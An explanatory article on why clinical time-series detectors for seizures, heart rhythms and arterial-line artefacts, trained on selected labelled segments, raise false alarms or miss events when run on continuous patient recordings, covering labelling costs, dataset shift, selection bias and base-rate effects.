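# Clinical time-series models trained on short segments and run on continuous patient data

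## From a labelled segment to an alert at the bedside

Hospitals record many patient signals continuously. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, an electrocardiogram (ECG) does the same for the heart, and an arterial line, a thin tube in an artery, measures blood pressure many times a second. Staff cannot watch all these signals, so researchers build machine-learning models to detect clinical events such as seizures, abnormal heart rhythms or spells of low blood pressure. They usually train the models on segments, which are short stretches of signal that people have selected and labelled. In use, the models run on the continuous recording, which also contains uneventful hours, signal from loose electrodes and gaps. How often events occur, and where they fall within the stretch of signal the model receives, also differ from the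 training segments. These differences can cause false alarms and missed events.

### From sensor to alert

A system at The Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto illustrates most of the steps from a labelled segment to a bedside alert. When a nurse draws blood through an arterial line, a closed stopcock lets pressure build up at the sensor until the nurse reopens it. The pressure trace rises and then drops, in a shape like a shark's fin. In *Needles in Needle Stacks*, Nagaraj, Goodwin and colleagues (2024) trained models to find this artefact so that the intensive care unit could count how often staff access each line. Frequent access is associated with more complications, and manual records miss some of the accesses. The event here is an action by staff, but the processing would be much the same for a seizure.

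The sensor delivers 125 readings a second. The model makes one prediction for each window, a fixed length of this signal. The team tried windows from 10 to 120 seconds and reported live results for 60 seconds, which is 7,500 readings. Software first rescales each window by the mean and spread of the preceding ten minutes, which removes the patient's usual pressure level but keeps the size of the artefact relative to the normal pulse. The model, a small convolutional neural network (a network that applies learned filters along the signal), then returns a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the window contains a line access.

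The window then moves forward by a fixed time, the step, and the model scores again. A recording of length T, with window W and step S, gives ⌊(T − W)/S⌋ + 1 scores. With a 60-second window and a 10-second step, the model produces 8,635 scores per patient per day, and almost every moment falls inside six windows, whose scores must be combined. *LookAroundNet* (2026), a seizure detector for EEG, moves its window by 2 seconds and averages the overlapping predictions. Nagaraj and colleagues use a weighted average, with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve giving the nearest windows the most weight. Smoothed scores above a threshold, often 0.5, count as positive, and neighbouring positive windows form one detected event. From November 2023 to February 2024, the SickKids system condensed more than 150 million scores into about 25,000 events in over 400 patients. The team was still checking live detections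 against bedside observation, so these totals don't measure accuracy.

The final output of the SickKids system is a log, whereas a seizure detector on a hospital ward may produce alerts. An alert is a single notification to staff based on one or more positive windows, so the designers have to decide how many positive windows trigger one and how soon another may follow. Smoothing also matters more for alerts because it can delay them. The SickKids system averages scores from before and after each moment, so the score for that moment is complete only once later windows have arrived, which is harmless in a log but would hold up an alert.

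### Where the training examples come from

For the training examples, an observer at the bedside wrote down each line access, and the SickKids team matched every note to its artefact in the stored signal. This gave about 1,800 arterial-line events from 2016 to 2018. The team then cut non-overlapping segments of the same length as the window and labelled each one 1 if it contained a line access and 0 if it did not. They deliberately included other artefacts, such as those from patient movement, in the segments labelled 0, so that training would penalise the model for flagging them. Because the observer had covered complete periods, the team could treat everything without a note as a true non-event. Labels of this quality take a lot of expert time, which is one reason labelled datasets are often small, as Vavaroutas, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe them in *ADAPTOOD*, a study of ECG models.

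Even with such complete labels, Nagaraj and colleagues had to decide how many segments of each kind to keep. They chose a favourable balance between the classes and call the resulting training set "intentionally" out of distribution, meaning that it does not follow the frequencies of real monitoring. For the 60-second arterial-line model, the published average precision, sensitivity and false positive rate imply that roughly 12% of the held-out segments contained an event. A similar rough calculation for a year of continuous recording from one bed gives about 1%.

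### Detection and early warning

A detection model estimates whether an event is happening now, while an early-warning model estimates whether one will happen soon. For a window that ends at time t, the detection label is 1 if an event overlaps the window. The early-warning label is 1 if an event begins between t and t + H, where H is the warning horizon, perhaps ten minutes or several hours.

Detection and early warning need different training data. An expert can often label a segment for detection by looking at it, but the label for early warning depends on what happened after the segment ended. Whoever builds the training set must also choose when the model makes its predictions, and those choices can make the task easier than it will be on the ward.

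In *SzCORE*, a framework for testing seizure detectors, Dan, Pale and colleagues (2024) describe uses for both live and later detection. Live detection helps staff to intervene during a seizure, and later detection on stored EEG saves doctors reading time. They treat forecasting as a separate aim, which may become possible if long-term monitoring reveals patterns in when a patient's seizures recur. Nagaraj and colleagues argue that detecting line access is easier than giving early warning of sepsis or cardiac arrest, because the artefact comes from the mechanics of the stopcock and hardly depends on the patient's physiology. That seems right, so good results on line access are weak evidence about sepsis models.

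### Counting right and wrong answers

The invented counts below cover ten days of monitoring one patient, or 14,400 one-minute windows.

| | Event present | Event absent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model positive | 90 | 143 | 233 |
| Model negative | 10 | 14,157 | 14,167 |
| Total | 100 | 14,300 | 14,400 |

The base rate is the share of windows in which the event is present, here 100 out of 14,400, or 0.7%. Sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of event windows that the model flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of event-free windows that it leaves unflagged, here 14,157 out of 14,300, or 99%. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged windows that contain an event, here 90 out of 233, or 39%. On a test set with 100 event windows and 100 event-free windows, the same model would make about one false positive, and its precision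 would be 99%.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) points out that, like precision, two of the most common measures in medical image analysis change with the base rate: accuracy (the share of all predictions that are correct) and the F1 score (the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision). A good F1 score on chosen segments may therefore fall in use even if the model handles each class as well as before.

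However, seizures and the alerts staff receive do not come in one-minute windows. Suppose the 100 event windows belong to 20 separate events, the model catches 19 of them with one alert each, and the 143 false positive windows merge into 60 further alerts. Sensitivity by event is then 95%, but the precision of the alerts is 24% (19 of 79), and staff deal with six false alarms per day.

Dan and colleagues recommend reporting both a sample-based and an event-based score. The sample-based score compares the model's output with the expert's labels once a second. The event-based score accepts any overlap with a seizure. It allows 30 seconds of tolerance before the marked start and 60 seconds after the marked end, because experts disagree about when a seizure starts and ends. It also merges events less than 90 seconds apart and splits those longer than five minutes. Dan and colleagues concede that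 these settings are somewhat arbitrary. The SickKids team counted a false positive only when a flagged window was at least 30 seconds from the nearest labelled event. False-alarm rates from two studies are comparable only if the studies counted in the same way.

Dan and colleagues leave specificity out of the measures they recommend. Event-based scoring has no clear way to count non-events, because an hour without a seizure could count as one non-event or sixty. Second-by-second scoring gives a clear count, but seizure-free seconds so outnumber seizure seconds that almost any detector gets specificity and accuracy close to 100%. *EEGAgentBench* (2026), a set of EEG tests for AI agents, uses the same style of event scoring and also defines no true negatives. A model that never detects a seizure gets an F1 score of 0 on these tests, but its accuracy on a long recording would be very high.

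### Three ways in which training data and use can differ

Let x be the signal in a window and y its label, 1 for an event and 0 otherwise. Let p be the distribution of the training segments and q the distribution of the windows the model is run on in use. Then p(y) gives the base rate of events in training, p(x) gives how common each kind of signal is in training, and p(y|x), which the model is trained to estimate, gives the chance of an event when the signal is x.

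Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs between the training data (p) and the data the model is used on (q), while the signals within each class stay the same, so q(y) ≠ p(y) but q(x|y) = p(x|y). Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. It is trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease, and in January it flags 5% of patients. The disease looks the same on the X-ray, but more people have it. A given finding is therefore more likely to indicate pneumonia, because by Bayes' rule p(y|x) = p(x|y)p(y)/p(x). A seizure detector trained on seizure-rich segments undergoes the opposite shift when it is used on a ward where seizures are rare.

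Under covariate shift, the mix of signals changes but the chance of an event given a signal does not, so q(x) ≠ p(x) while q(y|x) = p(y|x). Exercise and surgery alter heart rate and blood pressure, as Vavaroutas and colleagues note, so a model trained on ECGs from resting patients will receive different traces in an operating theatre. This is covariate shift if the same trace means the same chance of an event in both places. The mix can also change within one stay. *Generalised Label-free Artefact Cleaning for Real-time Medical Pulsatile Time Series* (2025) reports that the clean arterial pressure signal of one patient had four separate peaks in its distribution, probably because the patient passed through several physiological states. This is evidence only about p(x), and it is hard to check with clinical data whether p(y|x) stayed the same.

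Selection bias comes from how people chose the examples. The training data come from the same population the model is used on, but an example enters the training set only if it passes some filter, s = 1, so p(x, y) = q(x, y | s = 1). Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the example of a dataset of skin lesions diagnosed by biopsy. Doctors biopsy only lesions that look suspicious, so the dataset does not represent pigmented lesions in general. Selection bias is a cause, and label shift and covariate shift are patterns it may produce. Selection by label alone produces label shift, selection by signal alone resembles covariate shift, and selection by both can create associations that do not exist in the population.

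The signals within a class can also change, so that q(x|y) ≠ p(x|y). *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls this conditional shift and gives different scanners as one source. Training only on clear-cut seizures would have a similar effect even if the equipment stayed the same, so it is hard to tell from poor results alone whether a new device or the choice of segments caused them.

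Authors use these terms differently. Lipton and colleagues give "sample selection bias" as another name for covariate shift. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare*, use "label shift" for a change in p(y|x), which most other writers call concept shift.

### A mismatch that is there on the first day

Much of the medical literature on shift deals with drift, in which data change over the months or years after training. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, used the records of more than 40,000 patients to train a separate set of models for each year from 2008 to 2019 to predict deaths in one hospital. Both the data and the models' performance fell into two periods, before and after the hospital changed its system of diagnostic codes, and the change coincided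 with worse performance. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, describe a case in which kidney injury became less common over the years and a model's false positives rose.

A model trained on selected segments may never have had that match. Challen and colleagues mention datasets made up of "interesting cases", and developers who deliberately balance the classes because models learn better that way. They warn that, without a later correction, the resulting system tends to over-diagnose the rare condition. This can happen even if the patients and the hospital stay the same. Castro and colleagues distinguish selection, which alters how people gather the data, from dataset shift, which in their sense alters how the data arise.

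The terms do not always distinguish the two. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a review, distinguishes "data shift", a mismatch between training and real-world data, from "data drift", which is gradual. But its example of data shift also involves change over time: a sepsis alert had to be taken out of service when COVID-19 changed the patient population.

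The usual defences against drift are to compare a model's performance each month with its performance at launch and to retrain it on recent data. The monthly comparison will miss a mismatch that was already present at launch, and retraining will reproduce it if people choose the new segments the same way as before.

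## Labelling recordings and cutting training segments

Teams use short segments mainly because labelling continuous recordings in full takes too much expert time. In *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025) tested DeepRhythmAI, a commercial model that classifies heart rhythms, on 211,010 days of recordings from ECG monitors that 14,606 patients wore for up to 31 days each. Seventeen panels of three readers, mostly cardiologists, marked every heartbeat in 5,235 strips of 34 seconds to provide the reference labels. Johnson, Måneheim and colleagues (2025) report in a post about the study that this labelling took each reader over 30 hours, or more than 1,500 hours in all.

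The strips total only about 49 hours of signal, so each reader spent roughly ten hours on every hour of ECG. Those 49 hours are about 1/100,000 of what the patients' devices recorded, and labelling all of it at the same rate would take about 150 million reader-hours. Technicians had already annotated the full recordings in ordinary care, with the help of an older algorithm, but the study needed an independent reference because it was partly testing their work.

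### Why complete labels are rare

Labelling takes much less time when readers mark less. In *Automated interictal epileptic spike detection from simple and noisy annotations*, Mouches, Jung and colleagues (2025) estimate that an expert needs about four minutes to find the epileptic spikes in one minute of magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields of brain activity. Each spike lasts less than a tenth of a second. The four reviewers in *Automated Long-Term EEG Review* took an average of 3.3 minutes to review six hours of EEG from critical care patients. They had software to help them, and they judged how often certain rhythmic and periodic patterns occurred instead of marking every beat or spike.

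Reading recordings for hours also tires people. In *Interobserver agreement for neonatal seizure detection using multichannel EEG*, three experts marked the start and end of every seizure in recordings from newborns. The researchers encouraged the experts to stop after two hours and rest for at least an hour.

Each useful label takes more work when events are rare. For *TrendFinder* (Tsien, 2000), observers in an intensive care unit annotated 585 hours of bedside signals in real time over twelve weeks in 1996. Tsien turned these hours into about 123,000 overlapping examples for each signal. True alarms accounted for 1,550 of the examples for systolic blood pressure, but only 28 for respiratory rate. With so few, one of her methods, a decision tree, produced a model that always output "not alarm". The observer at SickKids could see each line access, but many seizures in intensive care have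 no outward signs, so someone has to find them in the EEG.

Storage is a smaller obstacle. A day of 23-channel EEG at 256 readings a second contains about 500 million readings, which take up one gigabyte at two bytes each. A whole hospital's recordings need much more space, but privacy probably restricts researchers more. Johnson and colleagues keep their ECGs in controlled storage, share them only with people who want to check the results, and refuse commercial requests. The website for Dan and colleagues' testing framework, EPFL's *SzCORE framework for validation of epileptic seizure detection algorithms*, lists only four public scalp EEG datasets that have expert seizure labels, at least ten patients and at least 100 hours of signal.

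### When readers disagree

Adding a second or third reader multiplies the work of labelling, and readers often disagree. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, reviewers classified 604 EEGs with a median length of about three hours. Among the files with a majority label, the five reviewers who read every file agreed 70.5% of the time, a figure that excludes the most disputed files. A majority found status epilepticus, a state of prolonged or repeated seizures, in 8 EEGs. Another 29 had no clear majority for any label, and the researchers counted them as negative. Some of those disputes may have been about other labels, but with only 8 positive files, a different rule for the 29 could have changed the results considerably.

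Other studies report much better agreement. In *Prospective evaluation of interrater agreement between EEG technologists and neurophysiologists*, Beuchat, Alloussi and colleagues (2021) found 97% agreement on seizures and status epilepticus in 1,528 EEGs of 20 minutes each. Percentage agreement tends to be high for rare events, because two readers also agree whenever neither sees a seizure. Agreement also depends on the type of pattern. In *Interictal and seizure‐onset scalp electroencephalographic patterns in malformations of cortical development*, agreement on the number of seizures in 34 recordings was 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it was close to zero for several rarer patterns, which the researchers attributed to the small number of examples.

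Some of this disagreement would remain even if every reader were careful. *Monitoring the Burden of Seizures and Highly Epileptiform Patterns in Critical Care* describes a continuum between seizures and other abnormal activity, where even specialists find some patterns hard to classify, especially without clinical information. In that study, at least two neurologists read each file, and more joined until a majority agreed. ECG readers also disagree. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* cites a study in which individual cardiologists averaged an F1 score of 0.780 against a consensus committee. A label decided by a three-to-two vote looks the same in the training data as a unanimous one.

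Readers also have to decide when an event starts and stops. The experts in *Expert and deep learning model identification of iEEG seizures* marked seizure onsets in EEG from implanted electrodes to a tenth of a second, while the annotations in *A dataset of neonatal EEG recordings with seizure annotations* have a resolution of one second. A fine time scale does not make the marks accurate, and Nagaraj and colleagues warn that their start and stop times may be wrong. If two readers place the start of a 40-second seizure ten seconds apart, and the team cuts the signal into ten-second segments, the label of one of the four positive segments depends on the reader.

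### From recordings to segments

Selection often begins with the choice of recordings, before anyone cuts them into segments. The figures below for the four public EEG datasets come from EPFL, except for the seizure rates, which are calculated from those figures by division.

| Dataset | Patients | Hours | Seizures | Seizures per 24 hours | Typical file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TUH EEG Seizure Corpus | 675 | 1,476 | 4,029 | 65.5 | About 10 minutes |
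| Siena Scalp EEG | 14 | 128 | 47 | 8.8 | Up to 2 gigabytes |
| CHB-MIT | 24 | 982 | 198 | 4.8 | 1 to 4 hours, mostly with short gaps |
| SeizeIT1 | 42 | 4,211 | 182 | 1.0 | About 9 hours |

The TUH corpus comes from the archives of Temple University Hospital. Its creators selected files that were likely to contain seizures, based on clinical notes and the output of seizure detectors. This selection gave them thousands of seizures from hundreds of patients in a modest number of hours of recording. It also removed most of the uneventful signal, and seizures that both the notes and the detectors missed were less likely to be included.

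File selection cannot explain the whole difference in seizure rates, because the patients differ too. The children in CHB-MIT, recorded at Boston Children's Hospital, had stopped taking anti-seizure medication so that doctors could study their seizures before possible surgery. Even a nearly continuous recording can therefore contain more seizures than the patient would usually have in that amount of time.

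Many teams centre each segment on its event. *Automating Weak Label Generation for Data Programming with Clinicians in the Loop* (2024) took 3,265 alarms for low blood oxygen, set the window to the length of the longest alarm and placed every alarm in the middle. Each segment then contains the whole alarm, usually with some signal on either side. Centred segments omit the view a running model gets first, when an event has only just entered the window. They can also include signal from after the event, which a live model would have to wait for.

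Mouches and colleagues cut 200-millisecond windows that overlap their neighbours by 60 milliseconds, and labelled a window positive only if the expert's mark was at least 30 milliseconds from both edges. Each spike therefore makes only one window positive, and that window contains most of the spike. But a spike marked close to the 30-millisecond limit can also appear almost complete in a neighbouring window labelled "spike-free".

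Balancing the classes gives the model enough events to learn from without a very large training set. DeepRhythmAI includes a separate classifier for asystole, a pause in the heartbeat. Its developers selected 11,670 strips with asystole or sinus arrest (a similar pause) and 20,292 with noise or electrode faults. Events make up 37% of these strips, far more than in ordinary monitoring. A balanced set doesn't show the true base rate of events, and a team can recover that rate only if it knows how much signal of each kind it left out.

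The asystole developers chose difficult non-events, since a loose electrode can produce a flat line that looks like a stopped heart. Controls from quiet periods are easier to collect and their labels are nearly certain, but they contain few signals that a model could mistake for an event. Tsien's data show how easily sampling can leave out the difficult cases. Of her 121,350 examples without a true blood pressure alarm, 2,109 (1.7%) came from false alarms. A random draw of 1,550 controls, to match the number of true alarms, would contain about 27 of them, and a draw restricted to quiet periods would contain none.

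Datasets built from alarms have the opposite gap. *SL-S4Wave* (2026) uses VTaC, a collection of 18,472 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and dangerous heart rhythm, from three US hospitals. Each segment lasts six minutes. At least two experts judged each of the 5,037 alarms in the labelled part as true or false. Every non-event is therefore a false alarm, and hours without an alarm don't appear. That suits a model that checks a monitor's alarms, but one that scans the whole signal also needs data from ordinary hours.

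Leaving out ambiguous segments makes the labels more consistent. In *A High Accuracy Electrographic Seizure Classifier Trained Using Semi-Supervised Labeling*, reviewers labelled recordings from implanted electrodes as seizures only if the activity clearly evolved for at least ten seconds. When the reviewers could not agree, the researchers dropped the recording from training, validation and testing. A model in use will still receive such signals, and the test results do not measure how well it handles them.

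Leaving out noisy data has a similar effect. Mouches and colleagues excluded four patients with very noisy recordings and chose ten others with good signal quality for the final test. Johnson and colleagues tried to avoid this when selecting their test strips. A program searched randomly chosen recordings for each rhythm, so nobody could favour clean or typical examples, and the panels also received strips with unreadable signal. Even so, a strip could be included as an example of an arrhythmia only if DeepRhythmAI or a technician had detected that arrhythmia.

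The window length also determines which events fit. Johnson and colleagues counted atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, as critical only if it lasted at least 30 seconds, so a 34-second strip containing such an episode shows little else. Dey, Goswami and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Classification of Vital Sign Alerts as Real or Artifact*, cut the first three minutes of each alert into three one-minute windows and gave each window the label of the whole alert. This turned 216 respiratory-rate alerts into 648 examples, but three neighbouring minutes from one patient carry less information than three separate alerts, and the alert's label may not fit every minute.

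Windows that are only partly filled by a seizure need a labelling rule. For its second-by-second scores, EPFL counts a second as seizure if the seizure covers at least half of it. Under the same rule, a 20-second seizure could never produce a positive 60-second training window. Counting any overlap as positive would keep that seizure, but it would also give a positive label to windows that contain only one second of seizure.

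### Cheaper sources of labels

Device alarms are free to collect and come with a time, but they are often wrong. In Tsien's observational study in a paediatric intensive care unit, 86% of alarms were false and only 8% were both true and clinically relevant. Experts can correct the false alarms, as they did for VTaC, but they don't see events that set off no alarm.

Clinical notes help find recordings that probably contain an event, as with the TUH corpus, but are a poor guide to when it happened. Tsien calls reviewing charts afterwards "grossly inadequate" for working out when a monitor gave a false alarm. She cites a study on general wards in which repeated episodes of low blood oxygen never appeared in the medical record. At SickKids, nurses would not normally document a line access made only to fix a problem with the line. If a team treats every period without a note as a non-event, it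 will label some real events as negative.

A rule can also label signals automatically, or it can select candidates for people to label. Hu, Rana and colleagues (2023), in *Interrater reliability of interictal EEG waveforms in Lennox–Gastaut Syndrome*, used an algorithm to pick out 1,350 moments of high power in sleep EEG, which three raters then reviewed and labelled in isolated 15-second segments. The raters did not see waveforms with less power, and the short segments left out most of the surrounding signal.

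Weak supervision labels data by combining many imperfect rules instead of using hand labels. Dey and colleagues applied it to alerts for abnormal respiratory rate or low blood oxygen, and believed they were the first to use it for vital-sign alerts. They analysed 423 labelled alerts from about 367,000 hours of monitoring. Expert clinicians had already reviewed a set of alerts and agreed on rules of thumb for telling real ones from artefacts. The team turned these into 8 rules for respiratory rate and 11 for oxygen. One rule labels a respiratory-rate alert as real if the monitor's rate is within 15% of the rate calculated from the breathing waveform.

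Each rule votes "real" or "artefact" or abstains. A statistical model then estimates how reliable each rule is from the pattern of agreements and conflicts, without seeing the true labels. If θⱼ is the weight the model gives to rule j, and vⱼ is +1 for a vote of "artefact", −1 for "real" and 0 for an abstention, then, with the two classes equally likely beforehand,

log [p(artefact | votes) / p(real | votes)] = Σⱼ θⱼvⱼ.

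The team converted the resulting weighted vote into a label for training a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. The method assumes that the rules' errors are independent given the true class. Several of the respiratory rules used the same breathing waveform, so a loose sensor could make them all wrong at once, and the method would count one error as several independent confirmations. Alerts that received no votes were excluded from training, which is another way of losing unusual cases.

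Dey and colleagues compared these labels with hand labels and with a simple majority vote of the rules, each time testing on patients who were not in the forest's training data. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen artefact above a randomly chosen real alert.

| Labels used for training | Respiratory rate: accuracy | Respiratory rate: AUC | Oxygen: accuracy | Oxygen: AUC |
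| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand labels | 0.886 | 0.898 | 0.903 | 0.964 |
| Weighted votes | 0.915 | 0.951 | 0.881 | 0.940 |
| Majority vote | 0.855 | 0.952 | 0.899 | 0.951 |

Weak supervision did better than hand labels for respiratory rate and slightly worse for oxygen, but small differences mean little with only about 200 alerts of each type. In both cases, the simple majority vote had a slightly higher AUC than the weighted votes. Dey and colleagues built their models within a few hours, but only because the clinicians had already done the slow work needed for the rules. The method also requires a rough estimate of the share of artefacts in advance, and they recommended it only for checking archived alerts.

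Later work on the same problem moved away from rules that experts write by hand. *Automating Weak Label Generation for Data Programming with Clinicians in the Loop* generated weak labels for oxygen alarms from a small number of clinician-labelled examples, and these labels were more accurate than those from expert-written rules. *Evaluation of a Data Annotation Platform for Large, Time-Series Datasets* (2024) notes that some methods for combining labels assume that all annotators are equally expert, which is often untrue in a hospital. More complex methods estimate the accuracy of each source. Like the clinician-in-the-loop method, *SL-S4Wave* still needs a modest set of expert labels. It first trains on unlabelled signals, then uses the expert-labelled VTaC alarms for fine-tuning.

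Model-assisted annotation lets experts correct a model's suggestions. In *A High Accuracy Electrographic Seizure Classifier Trained Using Semi-Supervised Labeling*, software grouped similar recordings, a person labelled the one at the centre of each group, and the others received the same label until someone checked them. An atypical recording can keep the wrong label if that check is hasty.

Mouches and colleagues measured how much such a review can change. They trained models on the original spike marks and sent the output to three experts, who rejected 1,229 of the 3,323 original marks (37%) and added 2,570 new ones. The team estimates that checking the model's suggestions takes about 40 seconds per minute of signal, compared with four minutes for a full manual search. But this assumes the model finds only about 40% of the spikes, so checking only its suggestions would leave many unmarked.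 The team had also kept only the three files with the most spikes from each patient's fifteen, so the corrected labels cover a selected part of the signal.

The models' F1 rose from 0.23 against the original marks to 0.42 against the revised ones. Some of that gain may be circular, because the experts could have accepted false spikes that the model suggested. Training on the revised marks brought no clear improvement on ten test patients whose recordings an expert had labelled from scratch. Random label errors did much more damage than the original mistakes, probably because those mistakes often resembled real spikes. This suggests that a team with little expert time should spend it on the test labels first, and that the experts should make those labels without seeing the model's output.

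### A record of selection choices

Selecting recordings does the least harm when a team can later trace how they were chosen. For each rhythm, Johnson and colleagues counted how many recordings the program had to search to find its strips. With those counts, they could weight the results back to the full population and report errors per 1,000 patients, even though they had chosen the strips to be rich in arrhythmias. EPFL's standard annotation file has fields for an event's start, duration, type and channels, and for the labeller's or model's confidence, but no field for why someone chose the recording. A team can record that reason in a short note kept with the dataset.

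| What to record | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Source: patients, dates, devices and total hours | 14,606 US patients from 2016 to 2019, one type of ECG device, 211,010 days |
| How each recording or segment was found | Clinical notes and seizure detectors (TUH) |
| Who labelled it, what they could see and how they settled disputes | Panels of three, unaware of how the strips were chosen, with consensus on every beat (Johnson and colleagues) |
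| Definition of the event and precision of its times | Clear evolution for at least ten seconds (implanted-electrode study) |
| Window length, position of the event and rule for partial overlap | 200 milliseconds, with the mark at least 30 milliseconds from the edges (Mouches and colleagues) |
| Where the non-events came from, including artefacts | 20,292 strips with noise or electrode faults (DeepRhythmAI's asystole classifier) |
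| What was left out or relabelled, how much and why | 29 EEGs without a clear majority, counted as negative (status epilepticus study) |
| Events and non-events kept, and the amount of signal searched to find them | Up to 500 strips per critical rhythm, with the number of recordings searched (Johnson and colleagues) |

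## How selected segments lead to false alarms and missed events

A team that knows how it chose its segments can predict some of the errors its model will make on continuous recordings. As before, q is the distribution of windows in use and p the distribution of training segments. Let s(x, y) be the chance that a window with signal x and label y enters the training set. Then

p(x, y) = s(x, y) q(x, y) / S,

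where S is the share of all windows that the team selects. Writing this once for y = 1 and once for y = 0, and dividing, gives the odds of an event in the training data for a signal x:

p(1|x) / p(0|x) = [s(x, 1) / s(x, 0)] × [q(1|x) / q(0|x)].

These odds are the true odds multiplied by a selection ratio, s(x, 1) / s(x, 0). A model that fits its training data well will reproduce that factor.

### What the selection rule does to the odds

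When selection depends only on the signal, the ratio is 1 and the odds are correct. This is called covariate shift, and it can happen when a team discards noisy segments regardless of their label. The model may still perform worse, because a simple model may fit the kept signals well but the rest poorly. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, predicted whether participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, smoked. Models trained on one age group did worse on another. Giving more weight to training examples that were more typical of the test group helped a linear model but harmed a more flexible one.

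When selection depends only on the label, it changes the odds of an event by the same factor for every signal, which is called label shift. If a team keeps every event window and one in 1,000 of the others, the odds in the training data are 1,000 times too high. The model can still rank windows in the right order, but a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true chance of about 0.1%, so a threshold of 0.5 flags far too many windows.

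Many teams balance the classes and also discard noisy signal. If they discard it at the same rate in both classes, s(x, y) is a product a(x)b(y), and the selection ratio is still a constant, b(1)/b(0). *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift* (He, Yang and Wang, 2022) proposed this as a model for data with independent biases in signals and labels. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) explains that it amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. Tasche adds that unlabelled data from the place of use don't determine the shift without further assumptions, so a team can't estimate the constant from the signals on a ward alone.

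When a team filters noisy events differently from noisy non-events, the model's predicted odds of an event are inflated more for some signals than for others. Because events are scarce, the team may keep a seizure with movement artefact but drop a control segment with the same artefact. Suppose it keeps every event window, one in 100 clean non-event windows and one in 10,000 non-event windows with artefact. The predicted odds are then 100 times too high for clean signals and 10,000 times too high for signals with artefact. If artefacts are fairly rare, correcting for the base rate divides all the odds by about 100, so a signal with artefact and a true event chance of 0.1% would still get a score of about 9%.

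Selection can unintentionally depend on both signal and label. Dockès and colleagues simulate a dataset for estimating tumour size from CT scans that is less likely to include patients who received little contrast agent. The dose changes how a tumour looks, so the relation between image and size in the selected data does not hold for patients in general.

The model may also learn to rely on the recording equipment. If most seizure segments come from intensive care and most controls from an outpatient clinic, the equipment helps predict the label in training. In *PhysioTRACE*, Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a similar shortcut. They prepared versions of each EEG with different references (the electrode or average against which the other voltages are measured) and trained a classifier on data in which reference and diagnosis were correlated. When they reversed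 that correlation on the same test recordings, the AUC fell by 0.20 to 0.22. A control classifier trained without the correlation kept its AUC. Because the team created the shortcut, the result is evidence of how much a shortcut can reduce performance, but not of how often one arises. In ECG data with real device labels, they found no reliance on the device for one pair of devices, but that pair had almost no association with the diagnosis.

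Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, describe such cases as label shift in a pair of labels, the condition y and a nuisance factor z, such as patient group or device. The signals for each combination of y and z stay the same, but how often each combination occurs changes. They argue against always removing the influence of z, because z can be informative if the condition really is more common in one group.

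### Signals that never enter the training set

*Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) describes the standard remedy for biased selection, which is to weight each training example by S / s(x, y) so that signals with a low chance of selection, s(x, y), count for more. This fails when s(x, y) is zero, because there is no example to weight. Tasche gives the general condition that anything that can occur in use must have a non-zero probability in training. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart-failure dataset that contains only men, which no weighting can make representative of the general population.

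Seizure datasets can have a similar gap in time. *Systematic Assessment of Hyperdimensional Computing for Epileptic Seizure Detection* (2021) and *Multi-Centroid Hyperdimensional Computing Approach for Epileptic Seizure Detection* (2021) both draw their non-seizure segments from CHB-MIT but leave out the minute before each seizure and up to 15 minutes after it. This exclusion is reasonable because these periods may contain seizure-like patterns, which would make them unreliable negatives. The gap covers at most about 5% of the dataset's hours, but a live model has to process such a period around every seizure. It may still classify those minutes correctly, but nothing in its training data makes that likely.

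### One event a day

A model that does well on selected segments can raise mostly false alarms on a ward just because events are rarer there, a difference called label shift. Suppose a model reads non-overlapping 10-second windows with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If a patient has one 60-second event in a day, it fills six of the day's 8,640 windows. On average, the model flags 5.7 of those six and about 432 of the other 8,634, so its positive predictive value is 1.3%. On a test set with equal numbers of event and non-event windows, it would be 95%.

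Perfect sensitivity would raise the 1.3% only to 1.4%. Specificity makes much more difference:

| Specificity | False positive windows per day | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 432 | 1.3% |
| 99% | 86 | 6.2% |
| 99.9% | 8.6 | 40% |
| 99.99% | 0.9 | 87% |

One false positive window a day therefore requires a specificity of about 99.99%. A small test set can't establish this. Even if a model makes no errors on n independent non-event windows, the upper 95% confidence limit for its error rate is about 3/n. Showing an error rate below 0.01% would take 30,000 windows without an error, or about 83 hours of signal. Neighbouring windows aren't independent, so the test would need more signal than this.

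Results from a real patient are similar. In *Automated Detection of Epileptic Seizures from EEG*, Kartali, Machidon and colleagues (2026) trained a small convolutional network on about 113,000 one-second segments from CHB-MIT, half of them from seizures. They tested it on patients who were not in the training data. For patient chb17, the network detected 83% of seizure windows with an accuracy of 83%, but only 1.8% of the windows it flagged were from seizures (its precision). These figures imply that its specificity was about 83% and that about 0.4% of the patient's windows were from seizures. With the same sensitivity and specificity on a balanced test set, precision would be 83%.

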